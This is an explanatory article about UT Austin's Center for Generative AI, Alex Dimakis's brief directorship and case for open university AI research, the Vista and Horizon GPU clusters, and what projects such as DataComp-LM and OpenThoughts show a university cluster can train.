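# Alex Dimakis and the Center for Generative AI at UT Austin

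## The center, its first director and its computers

The Center for Generative AI at the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin) is a research center for generative models, which are AI systems that produce text, images, protein structures or other data. Its main asset is a large cluster of AI chips, which the university's faculty and students can apply to use. The university announced the center on January 25, 2024, with Alex Dimakis, a professor of electrical and computer engineering, as its first director. Dimakis said at the time that open models, open data and peer-reviewed research are the safest way to develop AI.

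A model has open weights if its developers publish the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. It has open data if they also publish the data it was trained on, so that other people can inspect the data and repeat the training. Few universities own the hardware needed to repeat the training, so the case for open research at universities depends partly on who has the computers.

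### Why training takes many GPUs

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images for video games. They suit AI because a language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and running the model consists mostly of multiplying and adding them. Pretraining builds a model from scratch using a large body of text, cut into short pieces called tokens. After each batch of text, the software adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the text a little better. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller body of text, and usually takes far less computation. Researchers measure this computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

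A single GPU soon runs out of memory as models grow. With the usual training method, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes, because the computer also has to store the next change to that parameter and a running record of earlier changes. A model of 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 112 gigabytes (GB), more than the 96 GB on each of the center's first GPUs. A single GPU is also too slow. A training run of 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour) would take one GPU more than eleven years, while 500 GPUs could finish it in a little over eight days if they shared the work perfectly. In practice they take longer, because GPUs that train one model together have to exchange results after every step, so the speed of the links between them matters a great deal.

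### The January 2024 announcement

In *New Texas Center Will Create Generative AI Computing Cluster*, UT Austin promised 600 NVIDIA H100 GPUs and said the planned cluster would be among the largest in academia. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), a UT Austin institute that runs supercomputers for researchers across the country, would host the GPUs in a new machine, Vista. The center would focus on biosciences, health care, computer vision and natural language processing (the handling of human language by computers).

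The center was based in the Machine Learning Laboratory, which the university had set up in 2020 with a $5 million gift from two alumni. The engineering school and the College of Natural Sciences would lead the center together, with faculty from the medical school and researchers from the information and business schools. The university also wanted outside partners, saying that companies, health care organizations and public agencies were under pressure to work with academics on generative AI and that the center's experts would help them apply it. The center had an industrial purpose from the start, alongside the open research that Dimakis stressed.

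Sujay Sanghavi, a member of the center's scientific board, told the student newspaper, The Daily Texan, that many colleagues already had problems they wanted to solve and lacked only the computer. Jon Tamir, who led the health area, planned to shorten the development time for MRI scans and adapt MRI for neonatal intensive care.

The newspaper reported that the center would open in April 2024, and UT Austin held a launch workshop on April 18 and 19. TACC put the Vista computer into full production on September 4, and on September 16 the center began taking applications for time on it.

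### Dimakis and the change of director

Dimakis received a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2008 and spent 2009 as a postdoctoral researcher at Caltech. Much of the research that followed was in coding theory, including ways to spread data over many machines so that it survives when some of them fail. At UT Austin, Dimakis was both director of the Center for Generative AI and co-director of the Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning (IFML), according to the speaker biography in AI Council's *Alex Dimakis*. IFML is led from UT Austin and has been funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) since 2020.

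Within a year the center had a new director, Sanjay Shakkottai, another UT Austin professor of electrical and computer engineering. *UT Austin Becomes an AI Research Powerhouse with NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Davidson, 2025) quoted him as director on January 22, 2025. No public source gives the date of the handover or a reason for it. The center's team page, *Powering the Future of Generative AI*, lists Shakkottai as director and puts Dimakis on a three-person executive committee with Sanghavi and Adam Klivans, who directs IFML.

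Dimakis's other moves suggest an explanation, though it remains a guess. In 2024 Mahesh Sathiamoorthy, who had worked at Google DeepMind, founded Bespoke Labs with Dimakis, according to a biography of Sathiamoorthy from the conference organizer AI Engineer. The two had done research together when Sathiamoorthy was a graduate student. The company began by customizing models, then expanded into open datasets for training models to reason and tools for training AI agents. Bespoke Labs now lists Dimakis as its chief scientist and a professor at UC Berkeley, while UT Austin's *Alex Dimakis* lists him as an adjunct professor. None of these biographies gives the date of his move to Berkeley.

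Dimakis was therefore director for at most a year, and for most of that time Vista was not yet in full production. Most research using the center's GPUs has taken place under Shakkottai.

### Vista as built

Vista has 600 nodes, or individual computers, with one GPU each, and another 256 nodes with none. Each GPU node holds an NVIDIA GH200, which joins an ordinary 72-core processor to a Hopper-generation GPU. The GPU has 96 GB of fast memory. It can also use the processor's nearly 120 GB of memory through a direct link, so researchers can work with larger models than the GPU could hold alone. Data travels between nodes at 400 gigabits per second, and all exchanges between GPUs have to cross that network because no node has more than one.

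TACC has published conflicting labels for the GPU. Its system page, *Vista*, lists an H100, as does the university's announcement, but its *Vista User Guide*, last updated in June 2026, lists an H200. Judging by the memory, the GPU is almost certainly an H100. NVIDIA sells the H200 with 141 GB of a newer type of memory, while the version of the GH200 with an H100-class chip has 96 GB of the older type. The trade publication The Next Platform also identified the GPU as an H100 in *TACC Fires Up “Vista” Bridge To Future “Horizon” Supercomputer*. The name "GH200" probably caused the mix-up.

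A second discrepancy, in the GPUs' peak speed, matters more for estimating what the machine can train. The system page lists 990 trillion FLOP per second per GPU for 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training, while the user guide lists 1,979 trillion. NVIDIA quotes the higher figure for a special case in which half of the numbers are zeros and the chip can skip them, so 990 trillion is the right figure for ordinary training, though real runs reach only part of that speed.

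### Who paid for Vista, and who uses it

TACC announced Vista, the machine that includes the university's new cluster, about ten weeks before the university announced the center. TACC's *Vista* (2023) does not mention the center. It describes the machine as a bridge between Frontera, an NSF-funded supercomputer that was then the fastest at any American university, and Horizon, its planned NSF-funded successor. TACC intended to allocate time on Vista mainly through Frontera's allocation program, which serves researchers nationwide.

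TACC says NSF paid for it through a supplement to the Frontera award. The Next Platform used funding records to estimate the price at $12 million and was still seeking confirmation when it published the figure. Jay Hartzell, then the university's president, spoke in January 2024 of "our significant investment" in the center but gave no amount. TACC's and Hartzell's accounts can both be true, because a center also needs staff, faculty positions and later hardware.

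The best evidence of separate money for the center comes from TACC's executive director. In *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility*, Stanzione (2026) listed $6 million in one-time funds for AI hardware, marked "CGAI and faculty hiring" (CGAI is the center's abbreviation). The entry is listed between two lines of university money, so UT Austin probably provided the funds. The amount is much less than the $90 million TACC received from the federal government in 2025. Stanzione did not specify which hardware the $6 million bought.

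Neither the user guide nor the university's announcements state how much of Vista the center controls. The university describes the center's computing as reserved for its own faculty and students. In its September 2024 production announcement, "TACC's *Vista*," TACC offered time on the machine to researchers anywhere in the United States through Frontera and the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a federal program that gives scientists access to computing.

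Outside groups use Vista on a large scale. TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026) quotes David Hardy, a programmer at the University of Illinois, on tests of a molecular simulation program across 512 of Vista's nodes. Only 256 nodes lack a GPU, so the tests must have used at least 256 of the 600 GPUs. They probably used 512, since Hardy's group was tuning the GPU version of its program. The center shares the 600 GPUs with other users, and the number set aside for UT Austin is unknown.

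### How the center grants time

The center published its rules in Center for Generative AI's *Call for Proposals for Vista GPU Resources* and expected to make the first awards by mid-October 2024. TACC keeps accounts in "service units" (SUs), and on Vista's GPU nodes one SU is one GPU-hour. The center offers three kinds of grant:

| Grant | Size | Expires after | Meant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | up to 1,000 GPU-hours | 6 months | early work that needs a longer period |
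| Standard | up to 5,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | ordinary projects |
| Large | more than 5,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | projects that have already worked at small scale |

Each principal investigator, the researcher responsible for a project, can have two active projects at a time. The center's scientific board reviews applications about once a month, and faster for urgent work. It judges technical merit, potential impact and feasibility, meaning that the models and datasets are ready to load onto Vista immediately. Applicants write two pages. Those seeking a large grant write three, and must also describe their earlier small-scale results and budget their hours. Anyone with unused computing time at the end can ask for three more months but must explain the delay. The short deadlines and the demand for ready data are meant to keep expensive chips from standing idle. The criteria do not include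 a promise to release the resulting models or data.

A standard grant of 5,000 GPU-hours is modest. It would run 64 GPUs for a little over three days, and it is roughly 0.4 percent of the 1.3 million or so GPU-hours that all 600 of Vista's GPUs supply over the grant's three-month term. TACC's regular queue on Vista limits each job to 64 GPUs and 48 hours. The university has said that the center's research often needs hundreds of GPUs in parallel, which requires a large grant and, under the published limits, a special arrangement with TACC.

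### New GPUs and Horizon

The center first expanded in January 2025. Davidson reported that TACC was running 72 of NVIDIA's next-generation Blackwell GPUs, the first at any university. NVIDIA connects all 72 directly to one another in a single system. This speeds up the exchange of results, which slows training when GPUs are on separate nodes. Shakkottai planned to use them to scale up models that generate both images and language. By then the center had 25 research projects, including a tool to help surgeons make decisions about organ transplants and methods for running language models in less memory.

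These GPUs may not belong to the center alone either. TACC wrote in July 2026 that national science teams had been testing their programs for Horizon on 72 Blackwell GPUs it had added to Vista. The center has the same number, but TACC did not say these were the center's GPUs.

On November 10, 2025, the university's press office announced in UT News' *UT Doubles Size of One of World’s Most Powerful AI Computing Hubs* that the center would grow to more than 1,000 GPUs and that the Texas Legislature had appropriated $20 million for some of the additional ones. The office did not say how many GPUs the university was adding, what they would cost in total or when they would start running. A total of just over 1,000 would be about two-thirds more than the original 600, and a second release in late 2025 used more careful wording, that the center's capacity would "nearly double".

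That second release, UT News' *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI*, also gave a much larger number, more than 5,000 GPUs, which is the total for the whole university. Over 4,000 of them were for Horizon, and the remaining 1,000 or so were for the center. NSF is paying for Horizon, which researchers across the country will share, as the centerpiece of a national computing facility in which it has invested more than $400 million.

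Horizon has arrived later than TACC first planned: in 2023, TACC expected it in fiscal year 2025. *The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility* (Schopf, 2026) reports that in May 2026 about half of the GPU racks were running and TACC hoped to admit its first public users around July. TACC opened the machine to early users on November 17, according to *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026). The 4,000 Blackwell GPUs are in place, and TACC will install the nodes without GPUs in early 2027. The November 25 version of TACC's *Horizon User Guide* still describes full production as yet to come.

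The center's researchers can apply for time on Horizon, as other American scientists can. They may be well placed to get it, because Schopf named NSF's AI institutes, which include IFML, among the facility's key users. The largest queue accepts jobs of up to 256 nodes with four GPUs each, or 1,024 GPUs. That is sixteen times the regular limit on Vista and about as many GPUs as the center is to have in total.

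It is unclear whether the center's own new GPUs are running. Yarbrough does not mention them, and the university has not announced that they are in use. The Vista user guide does not list them either, but its hardware list also omits the 72 Blackwell GPUs, so their absence proves little. TACC's totals suggest that they may be running. In slides from the first half of 2026, before Horizon opened, Stanzione and Schopf both gave about 1,000 GPUs for TACC as a whole. Yarbrough's figure for November is nearly 5,500, which leaves almost 1,500 outside Horizon. That increase of 400 or 500 outside Horizon is about what the center's expansion would add. But the earlier figure is a round one, and none of the three connects the increase with the center.

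## Dimakis's case for open AI research at universities

Dimakis gave his reasons for the center in three sentences of the January 2024 announcement. He told UT Austin that academia should continue to play a leading role in AI. Open-source models, open datasets and interdisciplinary peer-reviewed research were "the safest way to drive the upcoming AI revolution", and universities were "uniquely suited to shape this ecosystem". He did not explain why open research would be safest or what makes universities so well suited to it, and he did not mention computers. Turning his statement into an argument for a university GPU cluster takes roughly four premises:

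1. People outside the organization that builds an AI system should be able to check it. This is an inference from the words "safest" and "peer-reviewed".
2. Checking it takes the training data and methods as well as the weights. Dimakis called for open datasets, but the link to checking is again an inference.
3. Universities have an incentive to publish such things and the range of disciplines to study them. Dimakis said that universities are suited to the work and that the research should be interdisciplinary. The incentive is an inference.
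4. Universities can do this only with large computers of their own. Dimakis did not say so in the announcement. His colleagues came close to saying it, and the decision to build the center implies it.

### Why open research might be safer

"Safest" presumably means safer than development behind closed doors at companies. Openness could help in the way peer review does, by letting more people look for mistakes, though they can check only what the developers publish.

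Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks who now funds open AI research, makes this argument at more length in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). He writes that "safety is error correction" and that medicine, aviation and engineering progressed because people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and thinks this is a reason for more researchers to study it. Aviation is an imperfect comparison, though, because a regulator can ground an aircraft once someone finds a fault, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

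Dimakis's more detailed statements are mostly about competition. In the slides for *DataComp*, a talk from his time at UT Austin, he called it "a key problem for a competitive AI ecosystem" that most foundation models (large models that other people adapt to their own uses) are closed. The slides present safety as a set of precautions in preparing a dataset: the team filtered out toxic content, blurred faces and guarded against data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples for a model to learn from. Outsiders can check such precautions if they have the data, so the slides give some support to the idea that openness helps with safety, though they don't show that openness is the safest approach overall.

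Klivans favors openness because it lets more people use the results. He told Davidson (2025), in *UT to Lead the Next Gen of AI*, that machine learning is too often "locked behind proprietary walls". In UT Austin's *UT Expands Research on AI to Support Breakthroughs in Science*, he said that IFML develops its work as open source so that everyone can apply its models and algorithms. The Center for Generative AI describes a July 2025 podcast with Klivans, Dimakis and Shakkottai as a discussion of how open-source generative AI enables "broader adoption and innovation". Tamir, the center's health lead, came closer to Dimakis's point about safety. He told The Daily Texan that people could misuse generative AI deliberately or by accident, and that the center was a chance to work on this beforehand. This is a reason for universities to study AI, but they could do so without publishing their models.

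### What open data adds to open weights

Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) explains that open weights let people use and adapt models and avoid depending on a single provider. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, also publishes the training data and code for what it calls its fully open releases. Nathan Lambert, a researcher there, gave a practical reason for sharing data on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that data quality matters more than anything else to a model's quality, and that repeating someone's work costs far more without the data.

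DataComp, the project in Dimakis's slides, shows what researchers can learn from open data. In most machine-learning contests, the dataset is fixed and entrants try to build a better model. Dimakis, Ludwig Schmidt and their collaborators instead fixed the model and training code and asked entrants to improve the data, so a better score meant better data. They gathered up to 12.8 billion pairs of images and captions from the web, and entrants could choose which pairs to keep or bring in data of their own. The organizers' code then trained a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with text, and tested it on 38 datasets.

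The slides compare three CLIP models of the same size, each trained on a different dataset. ImageNet and ObjectNet both test how well a model recognizes objects in photographs.

| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | ObjectNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private dataset | 75.6% | 69.0% |
| LAION, an earlier public dataset | 72.8% | 59.9% |
| DataComp | 79.2% | 74.2% |

OpenAI had published the weights of its CLIP model but not the images. Anyone could download the model and measure its 75.6 percent, but nobody outside the company could work out which images were responsible. The DataComp team could study that question directly by changing the selection and training again. (The three models in the table come from separate projects, so the comparison between them is less strict than one between entries in the contest.)

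### Does training from scratch make a model interpretable?

The university made a stronger claim in November 2025, when UT News wrote that the cluster makes UT one of the few places that can train large models from the ground up, and that this is "critical to ensuring a model's interpretability and accuracy". UT News described interpretability as understanding which aspects of a model are most relevant to its findings.

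By that description, researchers can do much of the work with downloaded weights. They can record the values inside the model as it processes a sentence, or switch off some of its parts and see how the answer changes. None of this requires pretraining, and for a moderate-sized model it takes only a few GPUs.

Researchers need the training data for a different kind of question. If a model solves a difficult math problem, a researcher can use the weights to study the calculation that produced the answer, but has to search the training text to find out whether it already contained the solution. If a medical model does badly on one group of patients, a researcher can check whether that group was missing from the records it learned from. Neither check requires training a model, so when a developer publishes its data, as Ai2 does, people without a computing cluster can do this work.

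Researchers need to train models to answer questions about cause. To find out how a set of documents affected a model, they can train two copies in the same way, leave the documents out of one, and compare the two. Fine-tuning a finished model to forget the documents is a poor substitute because traces of them may remain. Researchers also need control of training to build a model that is easier to understand or correct. In TWIML AI's *Is It Time to Rethink LLM Pre-Training?*, Aditi Raghunathan of Carnegie Mellon University discussed a design that isolates specific information inside a model so that researchers can remove it later. They have to choose such a design before they train the model.

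So the university's claim holds for experiments on what training does to a model, but "critical" is too strong for interpretability in general. Even these experiments don't always need a large cluster. The DataComp team ran its contest at four sizes, the smallest with about a thousandth as many image-caption pairs as the largest, and Dimakis reported that the filtering methods performed consistently across them. If the same is true for other questions about training data, a small laboratory can learn a good deal by training small models. It would still need a large training run to study abilities that only large models have.

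### Why universities

Dimakis's slides end with a reason for universities to do this work: "Industry is not releasing datasets, so good for academia to do". In the abstract of *GenAI and Datacomp*, a talk he gave as the center's director, he wrote that legal and privacy problems were making it harder for companies to share data. He also wrote that data cleaning, once a chore for junior researchers, was becoming a research subject in its own right as AI models took over more of it. He thought synthetic data, such as captions written by a model, was ripe for academic work too.

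Dimakis argued that companies hold back their data, so someone else should publish some. He did not say that academics build careers by publishing, which would make this an argument about incentives. Universities also face some of the same legal problems as companies. DataComp's images, for example, came from the open web, have owners, and often show people's faces.

Closed companies benefit from the open data too. Dimakis listed Anthropic, Apple and Meta among DataComp's users, and said that blurring the faces had let many companies use this kind of data. This is a sign of the project's impact, as Dimakis presented it, but it also means that an open dataset can strengthen the closed developers he considered a problem for competition. Konwinski has a related worry, that academic work could end up only improving private companies' products.

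The claim that universities are "uniquely suited" is also hard to defend for open data, since Ai2 and LAION, the group behind the earlier public dataset, are nonprofits outside any university. The claim is stronger for the range of fields that universities bring together. UT Austin has a medical school, protein scientists and machine-learning researchers on one campus, and Tamir wanted to take the center's medical work from the laboratory into the hospital. Klosowski (2026), in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, argues more generally that universities and hospitals know which questions matter in a lab or on a ward, and can help test whether a model works outside the place that developed it. An AI company can hire doctors, but it would have more trouble getting a working hospital.

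### Why computers of their own

Sanghavi stated universities' need for large machines most directly when he said that his colleagues lacked only the computer. He also expected the center to attract students and professors. Klivans said at the launch that the investment would help researchers solve engineering problems that would otherwise take years of experiments.

When the university announced the expansion in November 2025, Klivans called it a "game-changer for open-source AI and research in the public domain", at UT and throughout academia. But researchers elsewhere cannot use the center's computing, so they benefit only if people at UT publish what they make, which the center's rules do not require. UT News, the university's press office, gave another motive in its second release that month, saying the new hardware at UT would support "America's technological dominance".

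Universities build few of the leading models. Klosowski cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that companies produced more than 90 percent of the notable models it tracked for 2025. It is harder to tell how much of this is due to computers, because companies also attract the researchers. Heath (2026) reports in *The fight to keep AI research in the open* that AI laboratories paid two to three times as much as universities a decade ago and now pay more than ten times as much. Heath also reports that the highest payers increasingly control the computing that researchers need. At a San Francisco meeting that Konwinski's Laude Institute convened in June 2026, participants worried that talent, computing and data were all collecting in a few closed laboratories (Heath 2026, *The AI frontier is closing*). More GPUs would help with computing, and perhaps a little with hiring, if Sanghavi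 is right.

Even if universities need large computers, they may be able to share them. Klosowski would like public agencies to fund projects in which institutions pool their computing power. Konwinski wrote that "the frontier has outgrown any single university" and called for a research commons that universities, companies and public funders would jointly support. He concedes that the commons would still have less money than the largest laboratories, but hopes that limited resources will lead researchers to methods the laboratories overlook.

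The best argument for a university having its own cluster is probably that researchers wait less. Someone who trains a model, finds a mistake in the data and retrains it can work much faster without applying to a national program each time, and the university advertises "frequency of access" as an advantage of the center. That is a good reason to have local GPUs, but it doesn't show that open research at a university requires them.

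### Small models and large clusters

In January 2025 Dimakis argued for small specialized models over one giant model. This seems to weaken the case for the center, because a university has less need for hundreds of GPUs working together if small models are the better choice.

It does weaken the case for very large training runs. A model with 1 billion parameters takes up only about 16 GB in training, so it fits easily on one of the center's GPUs and can be trained without the network between them.

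But building small models well may mean training a great many of them. OpenThoughts, an open dataset for training models to reason, came out of more than 1,000 experiments, according to SILO's *Data for training and evaluating agents* (2026). A large cluster helps with this kind of work because it can run many separate jobs at once, and the center's standard grants are better suited to such jobs than to one enormous run. Small models can also be made from larger ones. Atlas Wang, who leads the center's vision area, told The Daily Texan that the center could give only a small group access to its GPUs, so he planned a cheaper version of the model with only the information that research needs. This requires a larger model to start from, though it could be one that someone else has published.

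Small models may also be easier to check, which would fit Dimakis's emphasis on safety. Communications of the ACM's *The Case for Compact AI* argues for tools that are simpler than large language models and whose reasoning people can explain and audit. Small language models don't necessarily qualify, because they still have millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can tell how a model reasons by reading them. But they are cheaper to retrain and test than large ones, so more people can help check them.

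Dimakis had a business interest in the question by then. Bespoke Labs says on its *About Us* page that it aims to give everyone the tools to build "high-quality bespoke models". That interest is relevant when weighing his advice, though it doesn't show that he was wrong about small models or that he favored them because of the company.

### Dimakis's move to a company

Dimakis argued that academia should lead, then co-founded a company and left the directorship within a year, which may seem to undercut his case. But he remained a professor, and without knowing his reasons, we can't tell whether he had changed his mind about universities.

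Dimakis continued his work on open data at both the center and Bespoke Labs. While he led the center, the university's podcast AI for the Rest of Us, in *How AI is Accelerating Discovery*, listed DataComp-LM, a dataset for training language models, as UT's open-access dataset. Bespoke Labs then worked on OpenThoughts with Schmidt, his DataComp collaborator, who was still presenting the project in May 2026. Many of the same people were involved in both places. The company's page lists Giannis Daras of UT Austin and Negin Raoof of UC Berkeley, who had both written a paper with Dimakis and Shakkottai on repairing damaged images. It also names Greg Durrett, one of the center's language-area leaders, as an adviser.

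Bespoke Labs is still a business, and it hopes to become the standard platform companies use to prepare their data. It can publish a dataset when that helps the business and keep the next one private. But its part in OpenThoughts is evidence against the charge that Dimakis abandoned open research. It also weakens his original statement, because if a startup can help produce open datasets alongside academics, universities are well suited to the work but not uniquely so.

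## What the cluster can train, and what it cannot

Dimakis helped lead two open-data projects for language models, DataComp-LM in 2024 and OpenThoughts in 2025. They are a good guide to what researchers can do with a cluster of the center's size, although the DataComp-LM team did not use the center's GPUs.

### DataComp-LM

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) applies the plan of the earlier DataComp contest to text. The researchers gathered 240 trillion tokens of web text, the largest public collection for training language models at the time. They fixed a recipe for each of five sizes of training run and scored the finished models on 53 tests. They also ran 416 experiments of their own as a baseline for other entrants.

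Filtering mattered most. The team trained a simple classifier to recognize text that resembled good answers to questions, and kept only the top-scoring 10 percent of pages. The classifier judged each page by its words and pairs of words. This worked better than several more elaborate methods, including asking a language model whether each page was useful. Adding Wikipedia, books and other supposedly high-quality sources to the filtered web text made the models slightly worse on average.

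The team used the resulting dataset, with some extra code and mathematics, to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. It scored 64 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects. Meta's Llama 3 8B, whose training data is private, scored 66 percent and took 6.6 times as much computation to train. The team's model was weaker at code and mathematics than at general language tasks. These scores are now only of historical interest, but Li and colleagues list Ai2's OLMo 2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset among the later projects that built on the team's methods.

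### What small runs can predict

Small training runs need little compute, and their results are a fairly good guide to those of large ones. Li and colleagues prepared data in ten ways, trained models of several sizes on each version, and compared the small models' scores with those of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The correlation was 0.84 for the smallest models, 0.96 for those with 1.4 billion parameters and 0.98 for those with 2.8 billion. (A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction.) The results presumably carry over because spam and garbled pages waste training time at any model size.

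The table gives the team's estimate of the H100 GPU-hours each run takes, and how many complete runs one of the center's standard 5,000-hour grants would cover.

| Parameters | Training tokens | H100-hours | Runs per grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 8.2 billion | 26 | 192 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 240 | 20 |
| 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 740 | 6 |
| 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 3,700 | 1 |
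| 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 7,300 | 0 |

With one grant, a research group could compare about 190 datasets at the smallest size or train a single model for 3,700 hours. It could also do fifty of the smallest runs and then one 3,700-hour run with the best dataset, which would take exactly 5,000 hours in total.

But small runs can be misleading. At the smallest size, training on a rival dataset, FineWeb-Edu, gave a slightly higher score on the main group of tests than training on the team's dataset, 18.3 to 18.0. At 6.9 billion parameters, the team's dataset was more than five points ahead. The small runs were also nearly useless for predicting MMLU scores. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25 percent, and models from the three smaller run sizes scored about that regardless of their training data.

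The team relied on small runs less than one might expect from the correlations. It tracked about 859,000 GPU-hours, of which 83 percent went to models with about 7 billion parameters and only 0.2 percent to the smallest models.

### How long larger runs would take

The model with 2.6 trillion tokens would need about 69,000 GPU-hours, going by the last row of the table (7,300 GPU-hours for 276 billion tokens, multiplied by 9.4). All 600 of Vista's GPUs could finish it in about five days. Under the regular limit of 64 GPUs per job it would take about 45 days, and the researchers would have to save their work and restart every 48 hours.

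The experiments used much more compute than the final model. Li and colleagues estimate that the whole project took roughly 1.2 million GPU-hours, equivalent to 240 standard grants or twelve weeks on every GPU in Vista. A university can provide enough compute for a project like this, but not for many at once.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. At the rate of the two longest runs in the table, about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 67 million GPU-hours, or more than twelve years on 600 GPUs. Kaplan gave only an upper limit, so a particular model may have taken much less, but even a tenth as much computation would occupy the 600 GPUs for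 over a year.

These estimates optimistically assume that one project has the whole machine to itself, that 600 GPUs share the work without losing speed, and that Vista's GPUs run as fast as the H100s in the table. The table's rate is about 42 percent of the chip's ordinary peak speed, and Vista may fall short of that in a large run because of traffic between its nodes. Horizon's 4,000 GPUs would need just under two years for 10^26 FLOP at the same rate, but they are newer and faster, so the real time would be shorter.

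### OpenThoughts

The OpenThoughts team fine-tuned existing models, which avoided the cost of pretraining. The team wanted an open dataset for training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. A "teacher" model writes solutions to many questions, and a "student" model learns to imitate them.

In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to prepare such data. In a typical experiment, they changed one step, produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter student model on them and compared its scores with those of other students. They kept the best choice for each step before moving on to the next.

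Taking questions from one or two good sources worked better than mixing sixteen. Throwing out answers that looked wrong made no significant difference. Student models trained on answers from QwQ-32B did better than those trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1 itself scored higher than QwQ-32B on several of the tests.

The final dataset has 1.2 million examples, mostly in mathematics. The team trained OpenThinker3-7B on it, and the model scored 53 percent on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition for American high school students. DeepSeek's comparable 7B model scored 38 percent. The team had not used AIME 2025 to choose between methods, so it had not tuned the dataset to that test.

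However, the project depended heavily on companies' models. The student started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the teacher was QwQ-32B, both from the Chinese company Alibaba. OpenAI's models helped to select the questions. Anyone can inspect the project's 1.2 million examples, but Alibaba published only the weights of its two models, not the text from which they learned most of their abilities.

The team has since moved on to agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer. It released OpenThoughts' *OpenThinker-Agent-v1* with its datasets and code. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) then ran more than 100 further experiments and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 100,000 examples, which raised its average score on seven tests of agents from 22.8 to 44.8 percent. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-32B, previously the best comparable model with open data, averaged 40.9 percent.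 Of the five models the team tried as teachers, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest model but the worst teacher.

Experiments like these suit the center's grants. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 examples took 160 GPU-hours on GH200s, the kind of chip in Vista, so a standard grant would cover 31 such runs. The 160 GPU-hours don't include the computing needed to write the examples and test the models.

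The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. Open weights still don't usually come with open data. Raoof and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V4, for which DeepSeek published the weights and a paper of more than 50 pages on the model's design and training, but only two paragraphs on the training data. Li and colleagues made much the same complaint about Llama and Mistral two years earlier.

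### Whose computers the teams used

The center did not provide the computing for DataComp-LM, which appeared in June 2024, three months before Vista was in full production. Li and colleagues thank the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany for time on two of its machines and do not mention TACC. The paper lists 23 institutions, including Apple and the Toyota Research Institute. UT Austin contributed mainly people and money. Dimakis was one of the project's leaders, Sanghavi was an adviser, and IFML helped fund it.

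The paper also doesn't show what universities can do on their own, because the four people it credits with training the trillion-token models all had positions at Apple. Two of them also had positions at the University of Washington. Apple therefore probably supplied some of the computing, though the paper doesn't confirm this.

The center has a better claim to credit for OpenThoughts. Guha and colleagues acknowledge "the Vista GPU Cluster through the Center for Generative AI" and thank Klivans for help with computing. They also thank the Toyota Research Institute and supercomputing centers in Jülich, Dresden, Munich and Italy. They don't say how many hours each provided, so readers outside the team can't tell how large the center's share was. The paper lists Dimakis under Bespoke Labs and UC Berkeley and notes that he was at UT Austin for part of the work.

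For the 2026 agent project, Raoof and colleagues mostly acknowledge supercomputers in Europe. They name TACC as one of three other clusters that helped, and do not mention the center.

### What else the center has produced

OpenThoughts is the clearest case of the center's GPUs contributing to something anyone can download, namely the 1.2 million examples and the weights of OpenThinker3-7B. The model is fine-tuned from Qwen, so it is not an example of the training from scratch that UT News emphasized in November 2025.

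The results of the 25 projects that the university reported in January 2025 are harder to trace. Davidson named only a few, including the transplant tool, the work on saving memory, generating video with depth information, and generating images from a layout. The article does not link any of the projects to a paper, a dataset or a set of weights. Some may well have led to publications since, but the figure of 25 measures how many people were using the cluster, not what they released.

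Other research on Vista needs very little computing. *Walk fast but be careful* (2026) is about masked diffusion models, which can fill in several missing pieces of a sequence at once instead of writing from left to right. All of its experiments ran on Vista, and each model took about half an hour to train on one GPU. A researcher could do this on almost any recent GPU, though Vista's 600 GPUs make it more convenient to repeat the experiment many times.

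### The gap between universities and companies

By academic standards, 600 GPUs was a lot in 2024. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts Harvard's purchase at 384 H100s and Princeton's at 300. Academics who had any access typically had between one and eight GPUs. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop, describes such researchers trying out an idea on a workstation with one GPU, then moving to a handful of shared machines with eight GPUs each. Meta, meanwhile, announced that it would buy 350,000 H100s, nearly 600 times as many as UT Austin had.

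The gap had been growing for a decade by then. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) studied 650 notable models and picked out the quarter that took the most computation for their time. Academic laboratories produced about 65 percent of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Their share fell partly because they lacked money and often didn't have the specialist engineers that large clusters need. Academics increasingly studied models that companies had already trained, as the OpenThoughts team later did with Qwen.

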